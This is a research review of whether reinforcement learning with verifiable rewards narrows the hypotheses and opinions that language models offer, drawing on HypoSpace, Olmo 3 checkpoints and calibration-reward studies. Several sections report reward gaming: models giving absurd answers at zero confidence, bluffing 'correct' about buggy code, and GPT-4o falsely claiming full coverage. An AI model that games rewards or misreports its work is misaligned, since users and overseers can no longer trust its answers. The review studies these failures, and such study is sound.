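Every solution to a Countdown puzzle reaches the same target, and every correct method for the cookie problem gives 50. These experiments therefore measure how many ways a model reaches one conclusion, whereas rival hypotheses are different conclusions. A model could give ten arguments that all support tuberculosis, or weigh several conclusions fairly with only one argument for each.

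Most of the remedies have the same limit because they protect only responses that pass the check. Suppose the answer key lists tuberculosis for the patient with the cough. Darling would reward varied arguments for tuberculosis, but it would give no reward to an argument for pneumonia, however original or reasonable, and replay would not store that argument.

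## Rival explanations when the evidence leaves several open

Premise 3 is about rival conclusions, so testing it requires problems where several answers fit the evidence and someone knows what they are. The case of the patient with the cough is a small example.

### Why naming the favourite pays best

If the fair probabilities are 0.40 for tuberculosis, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.30 for a third diagnosis, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, always answering "tuberculosis" gets an average reward of 0.40. Guessing in proportion to the probabilities gets 0.34. No mixture of the three diagnoses does better than tuberculosis alone, because switching an answer from pneumonia to tuberculosis adds 0.10 on average. Always answering "tuberculosis" would still be best if the probabilities were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, just as Kitcher's chemists all follow a theory with a support of 0.51.

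This reward depends only on the diagnosis the model names. A model that names tuberculosis gets the same reward whether its credence in that diagnosis is 0.40 or 0.95, so any effect of the training on credences is a side effect.

The incentive changes if the model can give three answers and is rewarded when any of them is right. Naming tuberculosis three times still gives an expected reward of 0.40. Three independent guesses, each drawn in proportion to the diagnoses' probabilities, raise it to 0.71, and listing all three diagnoses raises it to 1.00. So the pressure to drop alternatives comes from rewarding one answer at a time, which automatic checking does not require.

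### A test with every valid hypothesis listed

Measuring coverage requires a complete list of the hypotheses that fit the evidence, which nobody has for most scientific questions. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) built three artificial tasks small enough for a program to list every such hypothesis.

- In the causal task, the model learns which variables change when an experimenter alters each one, and it proposes a graph of causes and effects. Suppose altering A changes B and C, altering B changes only C, and altering C changes nothing. A chain from A to B to C fits these results, and so does the same chain with an extra arrow from A straight to C.
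- In the block task, the model sees from above which squares of a grid are occupied and proposes how high each stack is. If three squares are occupied and a stack can be one, two or three blocks high, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 structures fit.
- In the genetic task, the model learns whether each parent has a trait and whether the offspring has it. It proposes a logical rule, such as "the mother has it and the father does not".

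In most of the tests, a model makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, and uniqueness is the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal. Recovery, or coverage, is the share of all valid hypotheses that the model finds. For example, if the block structure has 27 valid hypotheses and a model makes 27 proposals, of which 24 are valid but six of those 24 are repeats, its validity is 89% and its recovery is 18 out of 27, or 67%.

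The table gives average results in the hardest of the three standard settings for each task.

| Model | Causal recovery | Block recovery | Genetic validity | Genetic recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 65.1% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 95.1% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| Grok-4 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | 48.7% | 36.9% | 23.8% |
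| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 14.3% | 68.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3% | 6.0% | 66.6% | 11.0% |

Even the best models missed many valid hypotheses when there were more to find. On a causal problem with 160 valid graphs, GPT-5 recovered only 71.2% of them and Grok-4 recovered 57.7%. Every graph GPT-5 proposed was valid, so it would have scored 100% on a test that checked only whether each answer was correct.

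#### Whether the models saw their earlier answers

Chen, Lin and colleagues describe drawing independent samples from a fixed prompt, but their formulas for the three tasks make each proposal depend on the earlier ones. If the model is shown its earlier proposals, it can avoid repeating them, and a high score would show only that it can produce alternatives on request.

The scores show that the leading models must have seen their earlier answers. A program that had the list of 27 valid block structures and drew from it at random 27 times would find about 64% of them on average, because of repeats, and its chance of finding all 27 would be about one in 40 billion. GPT-5 and Grok-4 found nearly all of them. The test therefore measures whether models can produce alternatives when prompted for more, not how often they would offer a second hypothesis unasked.

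For the larger causal problem, a program that drew at random, with replacement, from a list of 160 graphs would find about 63% of them in 160 tries. If the models also made 160 proposals, Grok-4 covered slightly less than that and GPT-5 slightly more, although the program starts with the list and the models had to work it out.

#### What the genetic task measures

The low scores on the genetic task have different causes in different models. Dividing recovery by validity gives the rough share of a model's valid proposals that were new. For GPT-4o this share is about 21%, so most of its valid proposals were repeats. For Grok-4 it is about 90%, but 59% of its proposals were invalid. Only GPT-4o shows the kind of narrowing that premise 3 describes, while Grok-4 seems to have been unable to find more valid rules.

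All the models tended towards simple rules. In the hardest setting, GPT-5 found 68% of the valid rules with up to three logical operators, but no model found any with four or five. Scientists often prefer simple explanations too, and for good reason, so the tendency is a fault only if someone has asked for every possibility.

Many of the rules also make identical predictions, so they are not rivals in the ordinary sense. With two parents who either have or lack a trait, only 16 patterns of inheritance are possible, and a single observation leaves eight. Yet Chen, Lin and colleagues count 40 valid hypotheses in one case with a single observation. They treat "both parents have it" and "it is false that either parent lacks it" as separate mechanisms, although the two rules make the same prediction for every pair of parents. The causal graphs are better rivals, because an experimenter could distinguish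 the two in the example by altering A while holding B fixed.

In the case with 40 hypotheses, however, GPT-4o claimed to have covered all the possibilities when it had found only nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 and Grok-4 found 22. The researchers had asked all three models to explain their reasoning. A scientist who trusted GPT-4o's claim would stop looking too soon, even if some of the missing hypotheses were only rewordings of others.

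### Why reasoning models covered more

In the hardest setting of every task in the table, the five models that Chen, Lin and colleagues class as reasoning models all recovered more hypotheses than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. If RLVR simply reduced the range of hypotheses a model can produce, the models with the most RLVR should have recovered the fewest.

This counts against the simple claim that RLVR erodes breadth, but it does not show that RLVR made the models broader. The GPT-4o snapshot dates from May 2024 and the GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025. Newer models may also be larger and trained on better data, and any of these differences could raise recovery. RLVR could even have narrowed GPT-5 compared with an otherwise identical model that never received it. Finding out would require running the test on one model before and after RLVR, with the same prompts and number of proposals.

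The amount of reasoning a model does probably matters too. GPT-5 used an average of 1.28 million tokens per run and DeepSeek-R1 used 2.52 million, compared with 0.32 million for GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4 used only 0.39 million, and it had the lowest recovery of the reasoning models on all three tasks in the hardest setting. A model with room to reason at length can go through the possibilities in order and cross off those it has already given, and it could do this well even if training had made its first guess more predictable.

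There is less evidence about the models of 2026. *Before the Action* (2026) ranks them by the sets of hypotheses they propose in six domains, including biology, finance and social questions, using criteria that include breadth and distinctness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, winning 67.7% of its comparisons. GPT-5.4 won 49.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 19.7%, although an earlier Gemini model was among the best on the genetic task. The scores are relative, and the benchmark has no complete list of valid hypotheses, so a model could win most of its comparisons and still miss most of the possibilities.

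*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) comes closer to testing which hypotheses a model pursues. It adapts a psychology experiment by Peter Wason, in which people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and propose other triples to discover it. Someone who suspects "even numbers that rise by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and be told that it fits. That triple also fits "any rising numbers", so it cannot show which rule is right. Trying 1, 2, 3 would distinguish them, because it breaks the suspected rule but fits the broader one. The benchmark uses words and categories of meaning instead of numbers.

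Among the 12 models in *FALSIFYBENCH*, reasoning models generally did better than models trained only to follow instructions, though no model came close to the best possible performance. Models that tried to refute their current guess consistently did better than models that tried to confirm it. This again suggests that reasoning models are not worse at giving up a favoured hypothesis, but the comparison is between different models and has the same weaknesses as the one in *HypoSpace*.

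### Alternatives that appear only on request

Puri and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, because they started every version from the same eight-billion-parameter model. In their multi-answer method, the model gives several different diagnoses in one response and earns a point for each one that matches the answer key. They trained on 25,000 patient records, each with a set of plausible diagnoses, and compared the result with ordinary RLVR on one diagnosis at a time.

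| Training | How they obtained three answers | Diversity | Coverage | Single-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One list | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| One answer | Three separate responses | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| One answer | One list | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Several answers | One list | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

Diversity measures how much the three diagnoses differ. Coverage here reflects how many correct diagnoses a set contains, not the share of all admissible diagnoses. The last column gives the accuracy of the first diagnosis on a list, or of a random one from the separate responses.

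Asking the ordinary RLVR model for a list made nearly all its diagnoses distinct but raised its coverage only from 0.62 to 0.67, so many of the added diagnoses were wrong. Rewarding lists during training improved coverage much more than asking for them afterwards. In 30 answers from each model, the one trained on lists named about eight different diagnoses per patient, compared with about four for the one trained on single answers.

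The most important comparison for premise 3 is with the untrained model, whose lists had a coverage of only 0.31. Training on single answers more than doubled that coverage, although it never rewarded a list. Some of this gain may be superficial, because the check required an exact match to the name in the answer key, and training would teach a model which names the key uses. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that RLVR destroys a model's knowledge of the alternatives.

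Puri and colleagues report no diversity score for repeated single answers from the untrained model, so we can't tell whether it was above or below the trained model's 0.62. That low score shows that the trained model often repeats itself, but not that training caused the repetition.

Asking a model for alternatives does not always produce them. In a programming test, the model trained on single answers wrote an average of 2.09 different programs across three separate responses, but only 1.93 when the prompt asked for three at once. Multi-answer training raised this to 2.98. Similarly, asking for another method barely increased coverage in Zhou and Li's number puzzles. Naming a different diagnosis may be easier for a model than working out a different solution, since a name takes only a few words.

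Models also often notice that a question is ambiguous without mentioning it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognise ambiguity when asked about it, but when simply answering a question, they seldom asked the user what was meant. The Claude models asked most often, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions that came without context.

It matters to the patient whether the model lists pneumonia unprompted or only when asked, because a doctor who doesn't suspect other possibilities won't ask for them and will see only the top diagnosis.

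### Rewards for honest confidence

A model could make up for naming one diagnosis by giving an honest figure for how likely it is. The ordinary reward does not encourage this, because a right answer earns 1 whether the stated confidence is 0.40 or 0.99. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty based on the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. If the model states a confidence q, the reward is

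1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

For a diagnosis whose true probability is p, stating a probability of q earns an average reward of p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability earns the most on average. For tuberculosis, with p = 0.40, the highest average reward is 0.16, earned by stating 0.40.

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
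|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | −0.09 |
| 1.00 | −0.20 |

The model still earns less by naming a minority hypothesis. Pneumonia with an honest confidence of 0.30 earns 0.09, less than the 0.16 for tuberculosis. This reward can make the model's confidence in its top answer more accurate, but it still pushes the model to name only that answer.

The medical experiment fits that prediction. When Puri and colleagues trained a model on single diagnoses with the Brier reward, its stated confidence matched its accuracy much more closely than under ordinary RLVR, with an average gap of 0.02 instead of 0.34. But the model was somewhat worse at supplying alternative diagnoses. The diversity of three separate responses was 0.50 instead of 0.62, and the coverage of its lists was 0.49 instead of 0.67.

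The improvement in confidence also depended on the task. The gap fell from 0.48 to 0.13 on questions about documents from which the researchers had removed relevant paragraphs, but only from 0.56 to 0.53 on programming problems.

In the same document task, a model trained to list several answers with confidences tended to make the confidences add up to 1, as if the right answer had to be on its list, but the list contained the right answer less than 30% of the time. The gap for its first answer was 0.31, worse than for the single-answer model. Listing several hypotheses can therefore create false confidence if the model leaves no probability for an explanation it hasn't thought of.

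Training on correctness alone tends to leave models overconfident, but it may not be the original cause. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared eight reward functions under which a model never gains by deliberately answering wrong. Models rewarded for correctness alone were generally the most overconfident. The paper also cites evidence that pretrained models are already overconfident, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may partly preserve that overconfidence by providing no incentive to correct it.

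#### When a deliberate mistake pays

A small change to the formula can do serious harm. If developers double the Brier penalty to make honesty count for more, an honest answer with probability p earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

on average, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. For the patient with the cough, "tuberculosis" with a confidence of 0.40 now earns −0.08. "Sprained ankle" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, because the model predicts correctly that its own answer is wrong. The best policy is then to give an absurd answer to any question on which no hypothesis has a probability above one half. Those are the questions on which rival hypotheses matter most.

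Tan and colleagues found this behaviour in a three-billion-parameter model when they asked it questions about sets of documents, some of which lacked a relevant source.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and doubled penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |

The doubled penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up mainly where it was unsure. Some responses under rewards of this type were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy almost to zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems. In most tests, accuracy with the ordinary Brier penalty stayed close to that of the model trained on correctness alone.

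The logarithmic scoring rule, another common one, has the same defect. In a simple prediction task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with it soon gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. A confidence of 0 is perfectly accurate for an invalid answer, but the answer is useless. The model trained with the Brier penalty kept an accuracy of 34.4%.

### When a safe answer drives out a true one

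The rewards discussed so far check whatever the model answers, but many real rewards check one conclusion more strictly than another. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this case by asking small models whether a Python function was correct. A model received a reward of r if it answered "buggy" and gave an input that a program confirmed made the function fail. It received b, without any check, for answering "correct", which no set of tests can fully confirm.

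When a function is buggy, a model can bluff by answering "correct", which always earns a reward of b. An honest attempt to prove the bug with an example earns r only if the example works. If that happens with probability p, the attempt earns pr on average, so honesty earns more than bluffing when pr/b is above 1. One of the models started with p = 0.735, so the reward for a proven bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff.

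Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions, including two programming models, several logic tasks and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, but most runs well below it did. Just below the threshold, some runs recovered because the model became better at finding evidence. In one of the logic tasks, training raised the success rate of honest attempts from 0.77 to about 0.86, enough to make honesty the better policy again.

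A second version of the experiment tested whether improvement caused the recovery. It rewarded honest attempts by lottery, with the same average reward at the start, so a model gained nothing by getting better at finding evidence. Among nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with a real checker stayed honest or became honest again, and two ended between honesty and bluffing. In all nine lottery runs, the model ended up bluffing.

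Method B in Zollman's model has a fixed success rate, but here the less popular option improves with practice, and an AI model that drops it early never gets that practice. Bottman and Oblomkov found that developers can help by rewarding honest attempts generously at first and reducing the reward later. In a harder logic task, three runs that began with this generous phase stayed at least 67% honest. Three runs with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, then partly recovered.

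Giving a larger reward for the less popular conclusion helps only up to a point. When pr/b was 3, the two programming models became good at reporting bugs, but they also called more bug-free functions buggy. They recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct functions as correct, down from 80% and 74% before this training. A reward for unusual hypotheses could similarly teach a model to raise them when the evidence is against them.

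The same arithmetic applies when the model can also answer "I don't know". Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −0.5, and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering then beats "I don't know" on average only if the probability of being right is above one third. "Tuberculosis", at 40%, averages 0.10, but "pneumonia", at 30%, averages −0.05. A penalty that developers introduce to discourage guessing can therefore discourage a model from giving minority hypotheses while it still gives the favourite.

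The bluffing models still held the information they had stopped reporting. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell whether a statement followed from the given facts and rules. They fitted it before reinforcement learning on one of the logic tasks, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Given one statement that followed and one that did not, the probe still scored the one that followed higher between 92% and 99% of the time. At its original cutoff, however, it misclassified most of the statements that did not follow.

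## Contested questions with no answer key

Verifiers can grade sums and programs, but not opinions on inheritance tax or explanations of why a war began. If RLVR makes models narrower on such questions, the effect must carry over from mathematics and code, as assumed in premise 4. A fair test needs the same model before and after RLVR, a set of disputed questions, and a way to separate the effect of RLVR from the effects of other training stages.

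The Allen Institute for AI made such a test possible by releasing checkpoints of Olmo 3, which are versions saved after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of them, all with seven billion parameters and trained from the same base model.

### Three routes from one base model

Apart from the base model itself, the checkpoints belong to three lines.

- The three Think models reason at length before they answer. The first learned to imitate answers by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training produced the second, and RLVR the third.
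- The three Instruct models answer directly. Their line starts from the first Think model, which the developers retrained on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including several GPT models. Preference training and RLVR followed.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped imitation and preference training. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture. Two of the six trained for more steps than the others.

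Karouzos and colleagues gave every model 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They drew 16 responses to each prompt, removed any reasoning, and compared the final answers in four ways. The first measure, semantic diversity, uses a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the distance between pairs of answers. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same. The second uses the same distances to calculate an effective number of different answers among the 16. The third counts distinct sequences of words, and the fourth uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers support or contradict each other.

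The table shows how much each stage changed semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over all the tasks.

| Line | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Imitation caused most of the loss in both lines that used it. The Instruct figure of −38 also includes a partial recovery, because that line began with a model that had already lost 62%. Retraining on more varied sources restored some of the loss, but preference training then removed most of that gain.

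PRISM, a collection of prompts on contested topics, is the most relevant of the 15 sets.

| Model | Semantic diversity | Effective number of answers | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.408 | 4.6 | 1.09 |
| RL-Zero (range of six) | 0.367–0.400 | 4.2–4.6 | 1.06–1.09 |
| Think, after imitation | 0.100 | 1.7 | 1.04 |
| Think, after RLVR | 0.091 | 1.6 | 1.04 |
| Instruct, after imitation | 0.141 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
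| Instruct, after RLVR | 0.090 | 1.6 | 0.95 |

The RLVR stage changed these scores on contested topics very little. It raised Think's semantic diversity from 0.089 to 0.091 and lowered Instruct's from 0.096 to 0.090, a drop equal to about 1.5% of the base model's diversity. On school mathematics, the kind of problem RLVR trains on, Instruct's drop at this stage equaled 37% of the base model's diversity.

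A casual reader might not notice the convergence on PRISM, because the answers became more similar in meaning while their wording became more varied. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in the final Think model.

Semantic diversity is only a rough guide to the range of opinions, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge. An answer for conscription and an answer against it may score as similar because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary, while two answers against it may score as further apart if one is about cost and the other about liberty. The contradiction score comes closer to measuring disagreement. A value above 1 means that answers contradict each other more than they support each other. Think stays just above 1 and Instruct falls below it, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different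 points of view or inconsistency.

### When the popular answer is wrong

TruthfulQA, another of the 15 sets, contains questions that invite a common misconception. The true answer is often a minority answer among a model's samples, so these questions come close to testing whether a model considers minority hypotheses. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered truthfully at least once in 16 attempts.

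| Line | Base | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 28.5 | 21.5 | 13.8 | 19.3 |
| Instruct | 28.5 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| RL-Zero | 28.5 | none | none | 27.5–30.6 |

All the scores are low, so the differences between stages are more informative than the levels. True answers became rarer during imitation and preference training, but RLVR brought some of them back in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that such recoveries may happen because Olmo's RLVR stage has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the model can return to answers that earlier stages had suppressed if they earn a reward.

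Taking the most common of the 16 answers made every model less accurate on these questions. The final Think model's accuracy fell from 8.6% with a single answer to 6.9% with the most common one. A user who asks such a model repeatedly and trusts the most common answer will therefore be misled slightly more often than one who asks once.

### How much the 93% proves

The RL-Zero models provide the cleanest test of premise 4 because they were trained directly from the base model, with no other stage in between. But they learned little, so they had little opportunity to narrow. They solved between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

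One of the two longer runs seems to answer this objection, but the model may have learned mainly to present its code in the form that one programming test expects. Training on code raised its success rate on that test from 1.6% to 66.5%, and it kept 97% of the base model's semantic diversity on PRISM. On a second programming test, its success rate rose only from 23.9% to 25.4%. A much longer run, or a run on a much larger model, could still narrow a model's opinions.

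The 93% average also hides some larger losses. On Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, three of the six RL-Zero models lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's semantic diversity. Their effective number of answers barely fell, from 2.2 to about 2.0, so it is hard to say what they lost. The longer code run lost almost nothing on the same requests, so training on code probably doesn't have a steady effect.

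Some of the variety that the RL-Zero models kept from the base model was probably poor writing. On PRISM, a judge model preferred Think's responses to the base model's 94% of the time, but it preferred the RL-Zero models' responses to the base model's only 52% to 63% of the time.

When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, between 57% and 64% of the loss of variety in mathematics remained. The figure was 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, but under 10% for one of the programming tests, where nearly all the lost variety was in wrong answers. They can't make this calculation for PRISM because nobody can mark the answers, so it's unclear how much of the measured loss on contested topics matters.

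Since the study compares only final answers, it could also miss cases where a Think model's reasoning covers several positions but its answer presents only one. When Karouzos and colleagues switched the reasoning off, semantic diversity on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model itself rather than the reasoning format. On one summarization set, however, diversity doubled without reasoning, from 0.161 to 0.323, although the summaries became much worse.

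### Predicting how far people disagree

A model could give the same opinion every time and still be able to predict that many people hold a different one. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They took texts that several people had already labelled, for example as hateful or not, and asked models to predict what share of those people had chosen each label. The five sets of texts covered hate speech, three groups of emotions, and preferences between chatbot responses.

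Suppose two out of five people call a post hateful, so the true share p is 0.40. One score measures how far the model's prediction is from p. A prediction of 0.10 is off by 0.30, and a prediction of 0.60 is off by 0.20. The other score measures how closely the predicted and actual spreads of opinion, p(1 − p), correlate across many posts. The actual spread for this post is 0.24. A prediction of 0.60 gives the same spread but puts the majority on the wrong side, so Ni and colleagues needed both scores.

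One study compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, in 50 pairings that covered five model sizes, five sets of texts, and prompts with and without labelled examples. On the most disputed texts, where the minority made up at least a third of the labellers, the reasoning models had the smaller error in only 18% of the pairings. On randomly chosen texts, they had the smaller error in 62% of the pairings but predicted the spread better in only 40%.

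The low win rate makes the gap look larger than it was. The errors below are averages over the five sets of disputed texts.

| Models | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Chat models, asked to reason step by step | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Chat models, answering directly | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The reasoning models were consistently worse than chat models that reasoned step by step, but only by two to four percentage points. Without examples, the reasoning models were slightly better than chat models that answered directly. Reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem, because it helped the chat models. All three groups also did badly in absolute terms. The true share on these texts is always between one third and two thirds, so someone who knew that could guess one half every time and never be off by more than 0.17.

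Ni and colleagues read some of the responses to find out why the models differed. In 85% of the cases they examined, the reasoning model focused on the labelling instructions and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered how people from different backgrounds might react. They suspect that training on problems with one right answer encourages the reasoning model's approach.

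Their experiment cannot confirm that suspicion, because only one of the five reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, had gone through RLVR itself. The other four were Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's answers. The smallest chat model was a version of Tulu 3, whose developers do use RLVR, so in that pairing the chat model had received RLVR and the reasoning model had not. The result is better evidence about imitating a reasoning model than about RLVR, and in that respect it is consistent with the Olmo study.

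Predicting disagreement among labellers also differs from giving a hypothesis fair credence. A model may correctly predict that 40% of people will call a post hateful and still be certain that those people are wrong.

### Training a model to take one side

Dierking and colleagues studied what happens to the opposing view when developers deliberately train a model towards one side. They used nearly 3,000 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. The questions cover six pairs of opposite values, including individual choice and duty to a group, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of each pair.

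The training used supervised fine-tuning or one of two kinds of preference training, RLHF and DPO. It did not use checkable answers, and no verifier could check whether a traveller should plan ahead. The study therefore shows what can happen when developers treat a disputed question as if it had one right answer, but it cannot show what RLVR on mathematics does to a model's opinions.

The researchers measured three things on questions they had kept out of training. A model's default is the side it takes when the prompt favours neither. A question is steerable if the model takes each side when told to, and recognised if the model can say which answer belongs to which side. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1.

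| | Takes the trained side by default | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Fine-tuning replaced the default almost completely, even on questions about work and family, which were absent from training. The fall in the other two columns is more surprising. The model could no longer choose the opposing answer on request, and usually could not identify it either. Dierking and colleagues then trained these models only on questions about which answer matched which side. Both abilities returned, while the default mostly stayed where fine-tuning had put it. But the recognition questions closely resembled the steering prompts, so the model may have relearned how to read that kind of prompt rather than recovered a lost understanding.

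The losses were also much smaller when the model wrote freely. A judge rated how well its answers argued for the side that training had opposed, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model could still argue for that side, though less firmly. Part of the apparent loss is probably a habit of picking the trained option in multiple-choice questions, whatever the prompt asks. A model with that habit would score zero for both steerability and recognition, since each requires a correct choice for both sides.

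After DPO training, GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side nearly every time, whatever the strength of the training. At the gentlest setting, it could still be steered to the other side on more than 80% of the questions, but at the strongest setting this fell below 25%. A one-sided default is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost the other view.

Under the strongest RLHF setting, disagreement among the simulated raters made the model less one-sided only when they were almost evenly split. The model took the side favoured in training 92% of the time when the raters were unanimous, 93% when they split 75 to 25, and 70% when they split 55 to 45. With a 75 to 25 split, the reward model scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, so the minority's votes had little influence on the final model.

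A smaller test on political survey questions found a milder effect. Before training, the model already took the position of very liberal Democrats on 82% of the questions. After training, it took the trained side 93% of the time. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. One-sided training therefore does not always damage recognition, at least where recognition was poor to begin with.

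#### Matching a target mix of views

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several views in a model's default answers. Developers choose a target, such as half the answers for each side. Training keeps the usual KL penalty for leaving the base model, with weight 1/β, and adds a second one, with weight 1/η, for departing from the target mix. A smaller η makes the target more binding. At the optimum, the share of answers that take side s is proportional to

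(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α, with α = β/(β + η).

If ordinary RLHF would produce a 99 to 1 split and the target is 50 to 50, α = 0.5 gives about 91 to 9, and α = 0.9 gives about 61 to 39. The relative frequencies of responses within each side are the same as under ordinary RLHF, so the model can still learn to argue each position well.

A language model judges which prompts are relevant to the contrast and which side each answer takes. In two preliminary experiments, training shifted a model's answers towards the rewarded side of one contrast and brought their mix of views on a second contrast closer to the target.

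The method applies the target to all relevant prompts together, because estimating the mix for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet a 50 to 50 target by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest, so each question would still get only one view. For scientific questions, the target is also hard to choose. An even split makes sense for planning a holiday, but it would give a fringe theory of disease as much space as the leading one. Someone would first have to estimate the fair probabilities, and researchers disagree about those on open questions.

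### Sameness before any fine-tuning

The comparisons with a base model assume that its answers are varied to begin with. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that this depends on the prompt. They had three base models complete a metaphor about time. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with a cheerful, chatbot-style offer of help, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, Olmo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of cases and Qwen3 in 76%.

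None of these models had been fine-tuned, so the favourites must have come from pretraining. But the effect varied by topic. For "nostalgia", Qwen3's most common image made up only 16% of its answers.

Fortier and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning can make a model favour a particular metaphor. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics. When that metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of its later answers, compared with 1% to 12% when the metaphor used its sixth most common image. An example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and "river" remained the most common image. The researchers had to repeat an implausible metaphor five to seven times before the model adopted it.

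They also tested Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 on 100 open-ended requests at the later stages of training. Responses to the same request were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training and RLVR made them only slightly more so. The requests with the most uniform answers after fine-tuning were nearly the same ones after RLVR, with rank correlations between stages of 0.87 to 0.99.

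These results suggest another explanation for the large loss in the Olmo study. A base model can continue the same prompt as a forum post, a school essay or a novel, and some of its variety comes from that range. Imitation trains it to answer as an assistant. Part of the 62% may therefore be a loss of other kinds of text rather than other opinions. Comparing the fine-tuned models with a base model given an assistant-style prompt would show how large that part is.

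Preferring rivers to worms is very different from preferring one scientific theory to another, and Fortier and colleagues did not examine the pretraining text itself. Still, a model could plausibly come to favour an explanation in the same way, because it appears often in what people have written. The model would then give the majority view before any reward had reinforced it.

### Which stage deserves the blame

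Language models gave uniform opinions before training on checkable answers (RLVR) became widespread. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, asked models to review 742 books that readers had already reviewed on the website Goodreads. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the average for each book's human reviews ranged from 0 to 1, while the averages for reviews by Llama 2's chat version were mostly above 0.85. Wu and colleagues suspected that the model's training with human feedback had caused the uniform praise. If a current model seems bland or conventional, then, training on checkable answers is not necessarily the cause.

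In the Olmo models, imitation accounts for most of the measured loss of variety, and preference training for much of the rest. The small changes during the final RLVR stage may make RLVR look more harmless than it is, because the models had little variety left by then. Preference training likewise removed 23 points from Instruct, which still had some variety, but only 4 from Think, which had already lost most of its own. RLVR might do more harm to a model that still had its variety when RLVR began. The RL-Zero models did, and they kept nearly all of it, but they also learned too little for this to settle the question.

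There is therefore little evidence so far for the direct form of premise 4, that RLVR on mathematics and code narrows a model's answers to disputed questions. In *HypoSpace*, reasoning models listed more of the valid hypotheses than older chat models did, which also counts against it. Nobody has yet published the decisive comparison, which would test a large model on contested scientific questions throughout a long RLVR run.

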